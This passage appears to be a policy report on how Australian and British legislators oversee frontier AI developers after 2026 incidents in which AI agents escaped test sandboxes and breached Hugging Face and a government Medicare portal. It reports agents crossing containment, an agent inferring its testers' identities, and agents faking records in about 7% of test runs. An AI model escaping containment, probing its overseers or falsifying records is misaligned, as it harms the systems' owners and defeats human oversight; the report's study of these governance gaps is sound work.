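Those plans include a new AI safety regulator and a duty on developers to report incidents promptly. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* (2026) quotes Albanese telling reporters that the rapid review's recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". In the published text, however, Recommendation 3 is only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting within a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets neither a rule nor a start date, so the duty depends on a bill. In September the government hoped to introduce one by the end of the year, The Insider reported, but by November it was planning to do so in 2027.

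The effect of the time limit will depend largely on when it starts. If a developer had three days after documenting an incident, OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. OpenAI also took weeks to find the breach, and the law would have to require monitoring to shorten that kind of delay. The government is considering such duties, including security controls throughout development, the management of serious risks and independent evaluation of models.

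Companies may hesitate to report quickly if the report can be used to punish them. Recommendation 4 therefore suggests protecting those who disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules for cyber incidents. The committee's final report makes a similar proposal, according to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. Regulators could not use information from a compulsory report to impose a penalty, but they could still impose one based on evidence from their own investigations.

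This protection could conflict with another of the review's ideas, a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. The offence would apply to a company that developed a harmful model and did not take reasonable steps to stop it. In a case like the Medicare breach, where the victim noticed nothing, a prosecutor might have little evidence beyond the company's own report. Bot Mutiny notes that the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued for criminal liability because these companies are almost too rich to fine. But the more severe the penalty, the more a company has to lose by reporting an incident that nobody else has noticed. The protection would have to be strong enough to outweigh that risk, and regulators would need their own access to the developer's records.

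To address the problem of access, the committee proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Developers that train their models abroad, as OpenAI does, could meet the requirement through AI safety institutes in other countries. An evaluator with that access might have learned of the Medicare breach in August, and could have told the committee what OpenAI's staff knew. To rely on foreign institutes, Australia would need other governments' cooperation, and an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill may not have such access.

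The committee's 46 recommendations also included creating a standing parliamentary committee on AI. In the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, an earlier committee had already proposed a permanent joint committee on AI and emerging technologies to provide "effective and continuous" oversight. A select committee normally ceases to exist when it delivers its final report. Unless parliament creates a successor, there will be no committee devoted to AI that can ask OpenAI what the rest of its 50 petabytes contained.

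## British MPs' questions to ministers and the AI Security Institute

Chi Onwurah sent her questions about the Hugging Face break-in to Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, rather than to OpenAI. Narayan had recently begun attending cabinet. Unlike Sam Altman, he has to answer to Parliament regularly, and his government runs an institute that tests models from OpenAI and its rivals. Most parliaments would also have to question ministers, because few can summon a frontier developer.

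### Four questions for the minister

In her letter of 4 September 2026, published by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Onwurah asked four questions about the incident:

1. What did the government think it meant for Britain's AI safety framework?
2. What reporting requirements apply to such incidents, and did Narayan consider them adequate?
3. What had the government discussed with frontier developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing safety controls or containment, and how confident was it that they tested their models robustly before release?
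4. Did the government still think the companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient, or was it considering new legal requirements?

These are good questions about policy, but they would reveal little about the break-in. Onwurah did not ask whether or when OpenAI had told the British government about it. Nor did she mention the incident in AISI's own tests, which the institute had made public a month earlier. According to The Indian Express's *Why AI companies must keep testing powerful AI models*, that incident involved agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. Narayan told the newspaper that AISI had "caught it and stopped it quickly". He could have supported that claim using only the government's own records.

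Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chairs ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, and intended to remain chair after taking a global lobbying role with Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would prevent him from passing on commercially valuable information.

No published reply is known, so it is unclear whether Narayan replied by the 18 September deadline, or at all. Ministers have since addressed some of the questions in speeches and press releases, where committee members could not ask follow-up questions.

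### Byrne's complaint about AISI

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September about arranging a meeting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request his committee made in July. AISI had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne asked for a date in a sitting week and an answer by 15 September, and sent Narayan a copy.

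AISI had a busy summer, with its own incident to investigate, but it could have confirmed a meeting date in one email. The delay also mattered more than Byrne could have known when he made the request. Narayan and two other ministers gave evidence on 8 July, in what Byrne called the inquiry's final panel (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in eight days later, so members could not ask the ministers about it at that session. A meeting with AISI could have given them a chance to raise it.

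De Zoete wrote to Byrne in September, confirming that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes the letter. It is unclear whether he also offered a new date, and no public evidence session with AISI is known to have followed. The two sides may have met privately, since Byrne had asked only for time to meet, but a private meeting would leave no transcript for other MPs to use.

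The Treasury Committee got a faster response from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The committee's chair wrote to the NCSC about frontier AI models on 25 June (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The NCSC's reply (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026) is dated 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the break-in. The exchange therefore came too early to tell MPs much about the escapes, and the committee did not publish it until 2 September.

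### What AISI can tell Parliament

AISI has depended on the developers' goodwill from the beginning. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces its origin to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the companies.

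The AI Security Institute can tell Parliament most about its own tests, and it already publishes a good deal. In April 2026 it described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox. Despite precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was testing it, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent did not escape, but an MP could use the experiment to ask how much an agent in a supposedly closed environment can learn about the people outside.

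AISI knows much less about what goes on inside a developer. If Byrne had asked de Zoete who approved the restart of OpenAI's cyber evaluations on 7 July, de Zoete could have answered only if OpenAI had chosen to tell him.

Narayan has resisted suggestions that testing should be compulsory. When asked in October 2025 about requiring tests before release, he replied that AISI evaluated models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 since its creation, according to a parliamentary answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The following April, another questioner asked about independent safety assessments for systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records his reply that the great majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role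 was to build evidence for government decisions. Regulation at the point of use suits a bank that uses a chatbot to assess loans, but not a sandbox escape, which happens before the model has any users.

### The policy of no running commentary

In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it was testing or could access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

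The policy did not last. In May Narayan himself told the Commons that AISI had worked on Anthropic's Mythos before deployment, and in June a minister told the Lords that the institute had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Westminster Brief covers both exchanges, the June one in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Where | What the government disclosed about access |
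|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2026 | Written answer to an MP | Nothing about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Meta |
| 20 May | Commons questions | AISI had worked on Mythos before deployment |
| 16 June | House of Lords | AISI had Mythos and Fable before release |
| Early September | Cabinet Office statement to the press | AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release; nothing specific on Mythos 5.1 |
| September | AISI's letter to Byrne | AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 |
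| 12 October | Narayan's speech at Imperial College London | AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon |

If it was safe to name Mythos in May, it is hard to see why naming an Anthropic model in January would have endangered commercial secrets or national security. The government had a stronger reason to withhold details of a test still in progress, but the MP had asked about models already on sale. Ministers volunteered the successes, while AISI confirmed the one known refusal only after the Financial Times had reported it.

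### From the refusals of 2024 to Mythos 5.1

The Commons science committee, then chaired by Greg Clark, held an inquiry into AI governance from October 2022 to May 2024 (UK Parliament, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*). At the end of it, the committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, which it considered a breach of an agreement made at Bletchley Park. The committee called on the next government to name any developer that refused and to report the reason the company gave, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

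AISI has become much better established since then. It has tested dozens of models and published a trends report that the government says will appear regularly. But Parliament still has no routine way to learn of a refusal, and the January 2026 answer was nearly the opposite of what Clark's committee had recommended.

The reason for a refusal may also have changed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, only to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that it was the first Anthropic model AISI had not received before release, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. De Zoete's letter to Byrne, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, explained that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. In June the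 US government had temporarily restricted exports of two other Anthropic models.

Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the missing model at Prime Minister's Questions. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, replied that AI posed risks to national security but "could be the source of solutions", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. His reply did not answer the question about access, leaving AISI to confirm the facts to Byrne.

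Later in September, Politico cited anonymous sources as saying that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. If the report is right, Clark's remedy would have less effect than it might have had in 2024, because naming a company puts little pressure on it when Washington has asked it to withhold its models. Publishing the reason would still help MPs, who could then ask the foreign secretary about it instead of the company.

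By 12 October Narayan had announced that AISI had the latest models. He did not list them all, and nobody outside the government could tell whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked how secure the arrangement was, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. In the same speech he mentioned the break-in at the Australian government website and promised procedures for containing incidents involving AI agents and supporting the people affected.

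### The prime minister before the Liaison Committee

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other select committees, questions the prime minister several times a year. Its *Work of the Prime Minister* (2025) records that Byrne and Onwurah both attended when it questioned Keir Starmer. Burnham made his first appearance on 30 November 2026 and read out parts of a letter that AISI had sent him that weekend.

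According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the AI Security Institute told him that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this trend was accelerating. It was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Its letter (2026) appeared on the government's website the same afternoon.

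The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a passage in which AISI wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. A year earlier, the government had emphasised progress. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AISI's testers now needed several hours, instead of minutes, to find a general way round a model's safety rules. Both statements can be true because the 2025 figure measures how well a model resists people who want to misuse it, and a model could do well on that test and still leave its sandbox without any prompting.

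10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other governments to agree on:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about what they know, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

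The second and third are the most relevant to Onwurah's letter. Burnham is seeking prompt incident reports through an international agreement, which suggests that British law does not already guarantee them. He hopes to secure the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, though he acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. In the meantime he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but both arrangements remain voluntary.

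Britain does plan one compulsory reporting rule, in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and would cover essential services, data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. Downing Street describes the bill as mainly protecting organisations that might be attacked, and it would not obviously require a developer to report that its own model had broken into somebody else's system. The new rules also exclude government services, and ministers have promised only to review whether to include them. A British version of the Medicare portal breach could therefore fall outside the bill for both reasons.

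Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It may improve the government's decisions, but cabinet committees meet in private, so it will not by itself give Parliament more information. MPs received the AISI letter within a day because the prime minister wanted to quote it, whereas Byrne's committee had spent most of the summer waiting for a date.

### Does secrecy protect access?

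The government's best argument for discretion is that AISI cannot require companies to share their models. A company that dislikes having its product's faults discussed in Parliament can stop sharing, and the government would then know less than it does now. Some findings would also help attackers if published. Ministers also say private cooperation has made models safer, as one did in the January 2026 Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). They may be right, but Parliament cannot check this unless it learns which weaknesses AISI reported and which ones the companies fixed.

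A similar dispute arose in the United States over a White House plan for developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, under a framework the White House would not publish. Critics objected that the methods for approving medicines and testing cars are public. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* replied that the science is too young to certify any model as safe, and that the real value of early access is a head start on cyber attack and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway. He has a point about keeping the findings private. But the immaturity of the science is also a reason to publish the methods, because outside scientists cannot help improve tests they are not allowed to see.

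MPs also have reason to want an independent view of the government's relationship with AI companies. In 2025 ministers signed an agreement with OpenAI to explore using its models in public services, including justice and security. Onwurah called it "very thin on detail", according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. Clifford's move to Anthropic also raised concern about that relationship. AISI needs a developer's permission to test its next model, which gives it an incentive to avoid offending the developer. None of this shows that AISI is lenient with developers, but Parliament cannot judge whether it resists that incentive if MPs see only what ministers choose to release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

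Events in August and September 2026 offer a rough test of whether AISI loses access to models when it publicises its findings. On 4 August the institute published an unflattering account of models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra before release a few weeks later. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but it did so from every organisation outside the United States, so retaliation is an unlikely explanation. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that AISI can be fairly candid without losing its partners, and that discretion does little to protect its access when the decision is made in Washington.

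Ministers could disclose what access AISI had to models while keeping sensitive findings private. After each major release, they could tell Parliament whether AISI had the model beforehand, for how long, and, if the developer refused access, what reason it gave. For example, the entry for one model might read "received 12 days before release, cyber tests completed" and the entry for another "not received, developer cited US export rules". These entries would not help a hacker or a competitor much, but they would give MPs the kind of information that took a newspaper report and a letter from de Zoete to establish in September.

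A committee could hear the more sensitive findings in private. Parliament already has an Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members take secret evidence about the intelligence agencies and publish reports with the most sensitive passages removed. A similar arrangement for AISI would let a few MPs check whether ministers' public claims about testing matched the results. They would still learn about a developer's internal failures only if the developer had told AISI, and they would have to question OpenAI about its decision to restart its tests in July.

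## The Commons hearing with four developers and its report

Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee had meant to finish taking evidence on AI in July. On 22 September 2026 it reopened the subject by inviting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing on 13 October. That autumn it changed its name to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Byrne wrote to the companies that recent warnings from industry leaders and whistleblowers showed that British policy and international agreements were "not yet fit for the future", according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

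The committee put ten questions to the companies and asked for written answers before the hearing. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that the questions covered compulsory safety testing, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a model's release. MPs also asked whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by a model and evidence that people had lost control of one.

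These questions are mostly about what the law should be. The question about executives relates most closely to the events of the summer, but the person who approves a release may not be the one who allows a test to restart.

Developers have answered letters of this kind. City AM's *UK Treasury questions OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta over AI in financial services* reports that MPs asked six technology firms in 2025 about their role in financial services. The Treasury Committee (2025) published AI providers' replies that October. It is unclear whether all four developers answered Byrne's ten questions in writing.

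### What the developers told MPs

Tom Duff Gordon spoke for OpenAI, Liam Booth-Smith for Anthropic, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. All four work on policy, so MPs heard from nobody who ran security tests. New York's city council had heard from a slightly more relevant witness eight days earlier, when Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models.

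Byrne told the magazine Wired that he wanted the session to expose the companies' differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. The hearing did bring out the differences, as the table shows.

| Developer | Should safety rules be compulsory? | Incident reporting | Stopping a dangerous model | Models hosted by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some of them | Should be the first compulsory rule | Would investigate a warning at once, and could halt training or release | Does not always control them |
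| Anthropic | Yes | No separate answer reported | Would withdraw a model if shown convincing evidence | May be unable to switch them off |
| Google DeepMind | Did not endorse this; its priority is standards | No answer reported | No answer reported | No answer reported |
| Meta | Did not endorse this; Britain already has regulators for each sector | No answer reported | No answer reported | No answer reported |

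Duff Gordon called for compulsory incident reporting a week after his colleague Jason Kwon apologised in Sydney for telling Australia about the Medicare breach 83 days late. OpenAI had also supported independent assessments in September, according to TechRadar's *'Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and*. Larter's preference for standards is compatible with independent testing, because testers need an agreed way to measure a model. But developers can still decline testing unless the law requires it.

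Meta's position had barely changed since February, when Sherman told another parliamentary committee that Britain had "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems. Sector regulators supervise banks or hospitals that use AI, but none of them is responsible for checking a developer's test environment.

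MPs also asked what the companies would do if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned them that a model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Duff Gordon promised to give such a warning the highest priority, and that Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. The company would decide what counts as convincing, and AISI would struggle to produce such evidence about a test that a developer ran internally.

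Both men added that they could not always switch off a model running on another company's computers. This limit is real, because cloud companies sell access to developers' models from their own data centres, but it does not apply to a test on the developer's own systems. OpenAI could have stopped the ExploitGym runs at any time, including in the hours after the alert of 19 July.

Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which he said "didn't refuse enough", as evidence that the company takes safety seriously. Booth-Smith said of Anthropic's deployed models that "we think they are safe", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Both answers concern what the public receives, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased research model. A developer could be very careful about releases and still run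 tests in a badly secured sandbox.

Booth-Smith also told MPs that Anthropic considered cyber operations its most immediate risk, and that its Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. Such a model may also find vulnerabilities in the software meant to contain it.

The committee, which had been trying to meet AISI since July, questioned the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, in public at the same hearing. He acknowledged that AISI could not stop a company releasing a model the institute considered dangerous, and said it did not certify models. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AISI, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now.

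### Evidence from former employees

Four former employees turned whistleblowers also gave evidence. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, they questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can keep staff quiet.

OpenAI's old leaving terms combined a contract with a financial disincentive. In 2024 Vox revealed that the company had asked departing staff to agree in writing not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit documents. An engineer who left under such terms with shares worth £500,000 might want to tell an MP about an alert that a colleague closed too soon. She would have to risk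 all her shares on a lawyer's opinion about whether the agreement covers that conversation.

Whistleblower law may not help her. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes a June 2024 open letter in which current and former AI staff wrote that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. British law is somewhat broader. It also protects workers who reveal a danger to health or safety, and it overrides contract terms that forbid a protected disclosure. But a sandbox with an open internet connection might not count as such a danger. If Parliament made incident reporting compulsory, an employee who revealed an unreported escape would be disclosing a breach of a legal obligation, and British law already protects such disclosures.

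Parliamentary privilege stops anyone from suing a witness in a British court over evidence given to a committee. It would not bind a court in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Former employees of American developers may therefore have taken a larger risk than most people who testify at Westminster.

OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers shortly before the hearing may have added to that worry. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their warning that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

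### What the committee could have ordered

The committee invited the four companies, although news reports in September said that MPs had "summoned" them. If any had refused, the committee could have issued an order under its power to send for persons, papers and records. If the recipient ignores such an order, the committee has to report the matter to the House of Commons, which is the only body that can punish a contempt.

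The House has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since the nineteenth century, and its power to do either today is doubtful. Human rights law requires a fair trial before punishment, and the House would be both accuser and judge. In 2021 the Commons Committee of Privileges proposed making it a criminal offence to defy a committee's order without reasonable excuse, but Parliament has not enacted the proposal.

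Committees cannot enforce their orders abroad. Google DeepMind is the only one of the four developers with its headquarters in Britain, so MPs could order its managers to attend or to bring records kept in London. OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices, but an order to staff there would meet the same problem as in Australia, because the test logs are in California. The committee could not order Booth-Smith to appear even in London, because he is a member of the House of Lords and Commons committees cannot summon peers.

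MPs found a way round this problem in 2018. The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, chaired by Damian Collins, was investigating disinformation, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had repeatedly declined to give evidence. Collins learned that Ted Kramer, whose software company Six4Three was suing Facebook in California, was visiting London. The lawsuit had given Kramer access to internal Facebook documents that the court had sealed.

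Collins sent the serjeant at arms, the official who enforces the orders of the House, to Kramer's hotel to demand the papers. Kramer at first refused because the court in California had sealed them. Officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he risked a fine or imprisonment, and he handed over the documents. The committee published about 250 pages that December, and Kramer had to explain himself to the California court.

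The order worked because Kramer was in Britain, even though Facebook's own records were not. A committee looking for evidence about the Hugging Face break-in could likewise ask who else holds it, such as an outside reviewer or a victim's security staff, and whether any of them is in Britain. It would need some luck, because Kramer was carrying a laptop that gave him access to the files, and a developer's lawyers would now advise a visiting executive to travel without one.

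In a more typical case early in 2025, Google and OpenAI declined to attend a joint session of two Commons committees on AI and copyright because a government consultation on the subject was still open. Chi Onwurah, who chaired one of the committees, then wrote to both companies with four questions, a deadline of 2 April and a request that they attend any future session, according to Broadcast's *Select committee chair seeks answers from Google and OpenAI*. The consultation was a weak excuse, since a company can explain its views to officials and MPs at the same time, but neither company was penalised for declining.

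By October 2026 OpenAI had its own reason to attend the hearing, because it wanted Britain to legislate. Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología* reports that in September Duff Gordon had urged the British government to do so while the political opportunity lasted. OpenAI might be less willing to attend a hearing about its alert logs.

The hearing in New York on 5 October shows that a credible threat of subpoena can help get developers to testify. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council made that threat. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after the city subpoenaed it, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Those who came testified under oath, which Commons committees seldom require, but Menin complained that none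 of them could quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

### The ten weaknesses

In November the committee published its report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. The committee itself had no power to inspect developers, so it recommended that Parliament create a regulator that could. It asked the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, which would open with the King's Speech and last about a year. The regulator would be separate from AISI, which would supply technical evidence. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept.

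Part of the committee's case was economic. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that businesses would adopt AI more confidently if they trusted the safeguards. It then identified ten weaknesses in those safeguards, according to SCL's summary.

One problem is the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models. De Zoete and Little gave the clearest evidence of this when they described what AISI could not do. Anthropic's decision a month earlier not to share Mythos 5.1 had already shown the consequences. The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access".

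The bill would have to define that phrase carefully. An evaluator can learn what a finished model can do by sending it prompts, but would need transcripts and logs to learn what its predecessors did in a sandbox last May. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there. But if the US government had forbidden the developer to share the model, the developer would have to keep it off the British market, and AISI would still not have access to it.

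The committee also found that nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims. Developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Suppose one company holds back any model that escapes its sandbox in more than 1 in 1,000 test runs, and another allows up to 1 in 100. A model that escapes in 1 run out of 300 would fail at the first company and pass at the second, and both could truthfully say they release only models they consider safe.

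Under the committee's plan, the regulator could require independent verification of such claims. A significant change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Duff Gordon's example of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the proposal as much as it supports OpenAI. The company found a problem and acted on it, but MPs could not check whether it would have applied the same standard to a model it needed more.

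The weakness most directly relevant to the summer's escapes is the lack of controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment. The evidence for this came mainly from the incidents themselves, since the companies' reported answers at the hearing were about released models. The committee wants safeguards to apply during development and wants the regulator to be able to pause high-risk training and testing.

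Such a power could have mattered in July, when OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations two days after discovering that its package service had been compromised. A regulator that had learned of the compromise immediately could have kept the tests suspended until an independent party had checked the repairs. But OpenAI was running the tests in the United States, where a British regulator cannot order anyone to stop. The regulator could threaten OpenAI's sales in Britain, but that might take more than two days to work. It would have much more direct authority over tests at Google DeepMind in London.

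Containment also matters for the committee's proposal to require safety assessments before deployment. Developers would have to run more tests of dangerous abilities, often with some safeguards switched off. Unless sandboxes improve, this could lead to more escapes before release, even if the models were safer once released.

The committee's proposal for mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses has the broadest support. Witnesses described reporting arrangements as fragmented, and OpenAI had said that compulsory rules should start with incident reporting. Near misses would include a case like the package-service compromise of 5 July.

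A wide definition of an incident could overwhelm the regulator. METR found that agents faked records in about 7% of runs in OpenAI's transcripts. At that rate, if every deceptive act counted as an incident, a developer running 100,000 tests might have to file 7,000 reports, and the one about an open route to the internet could be hard to spot among them. A more workable rule would require an immediate report when a model crosses a containment boundary, and periodic totals for minor deception.

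The remaining weaknesses are less specific to testing. Britain has not defined which harms are unacceptable, and nobody has the power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment. The committee also found too few safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed. Developers such as Meta have published models that anyone can download, and no recall order would remove every copy. The committee criticised the arrangements for liability, compensation and whistleblower protection, and asked for protected channels for staff to report concerns.

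### The human rights committee's alternative

Two months earlier the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had also called for an AI bill. Both committees objected that nobody in Britain can test a model before release without the developer's consent, or block a release that poses an unacceptable risk. Their approaches were otherwise very different.

The human rights committee was mainly concerned with people affected by AI. It proposed a single independent body to oversee the whole supply chain. The body could set codes of practice and transparency requirements and impose sanctions. The committee would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of biometric data, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted people to know when AI is used in decisions that affect them.

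The human rights committee's plan would require developers to carry out due diligence while designing and building a system, although a duty to tell job applicants that software had screened them would not address sandbox escapes. Byrne's committee went further by identifying containment as a separate problem and proposing a power to pause tests. Parliament could combine the two plans, but a single body with a remit broad enough to include facial recognition might have little time for sandboxes.

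Several existing regulators also told the human rights inquiry that their greatest obstacle was a lack of resources, which is evidence against relying on new powers alone. A regulator with the legal right to inspect transcripts would still need people who can interpret them, and it would be hiring from the same small pool as AISI and the developers.

### Objections and the government's response

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, made the main commercial objection in the United States. At the end of November Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block training or releases, all of which resemble the British committee's plan. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape rules only they could afford. He argued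 that the big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but businesses building small custom models could not.

He has a point about costs, since a £2 million audit would be trivial for OpenAI but would ruin a company of ten people. Byrne's committee partly avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for designated high-risk systems. OpenAI had likewise asked that stricter British rules apply only to the few companies that build the most powerful models. The effectiveness of this approach would depend largely on who designates the systems, and how quickly they would add a small company's model if it became dangerous.

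Microsoft and Meta had told the human rights inquiry that they favoured more consistent international standards, because developers build and sell the same models across many countries. Byrne's committee agreed that Britain should seek international rules, possibly in a treaty, and gave ministers three months to publish their aims for the country's G20 presidency. It insisted that seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

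By convention, the government replies to a select committee's report within two months, but no formal response is yet known. Its earlier decisions suggest it will resist at least part of the plan. In September, ministers rejected a "kill switch" to shut down an AI model in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The committee's proposed power to suspend services would serve much the same purpose, though a regulator would issue legal orders to companies and would not need a technical switch.

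The same month, more than 70 MPs and peers urged Andy Burnham to support a ban on artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Downing Street refused, but said it was considering targeted measures against the most serious risks to national security. Sobel had introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence. Such bills seldom pass without the government's support, so a frontier AI law will probably have to come from ministers.

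On 30 November, Burnham proposed international guardrails that were closer to the committee's position, but he did not promise a British bill or a regulator. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* announced that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact the same day. That was more than Larter had offered MPs in October, though a pact between governments would bind his company only once those governments had made it law.

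## Independent checks by outside reviewers and the US audit office

Liam Byrne's committee called for independent verification because most of what MPs knew about the companies' testing came from the companies themselves. In 2026, two outside reviews produced evidence that no developer had written. In the first, METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI, with the company's permission. They saw records that no legislator had seen, but OpenAI decided which ones. In the second, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for the US Congress, tested four public chatbots without telling the companies that make them. GAO chose its own tests but had access only to what any customer can buy.

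### Six days at OpenAI

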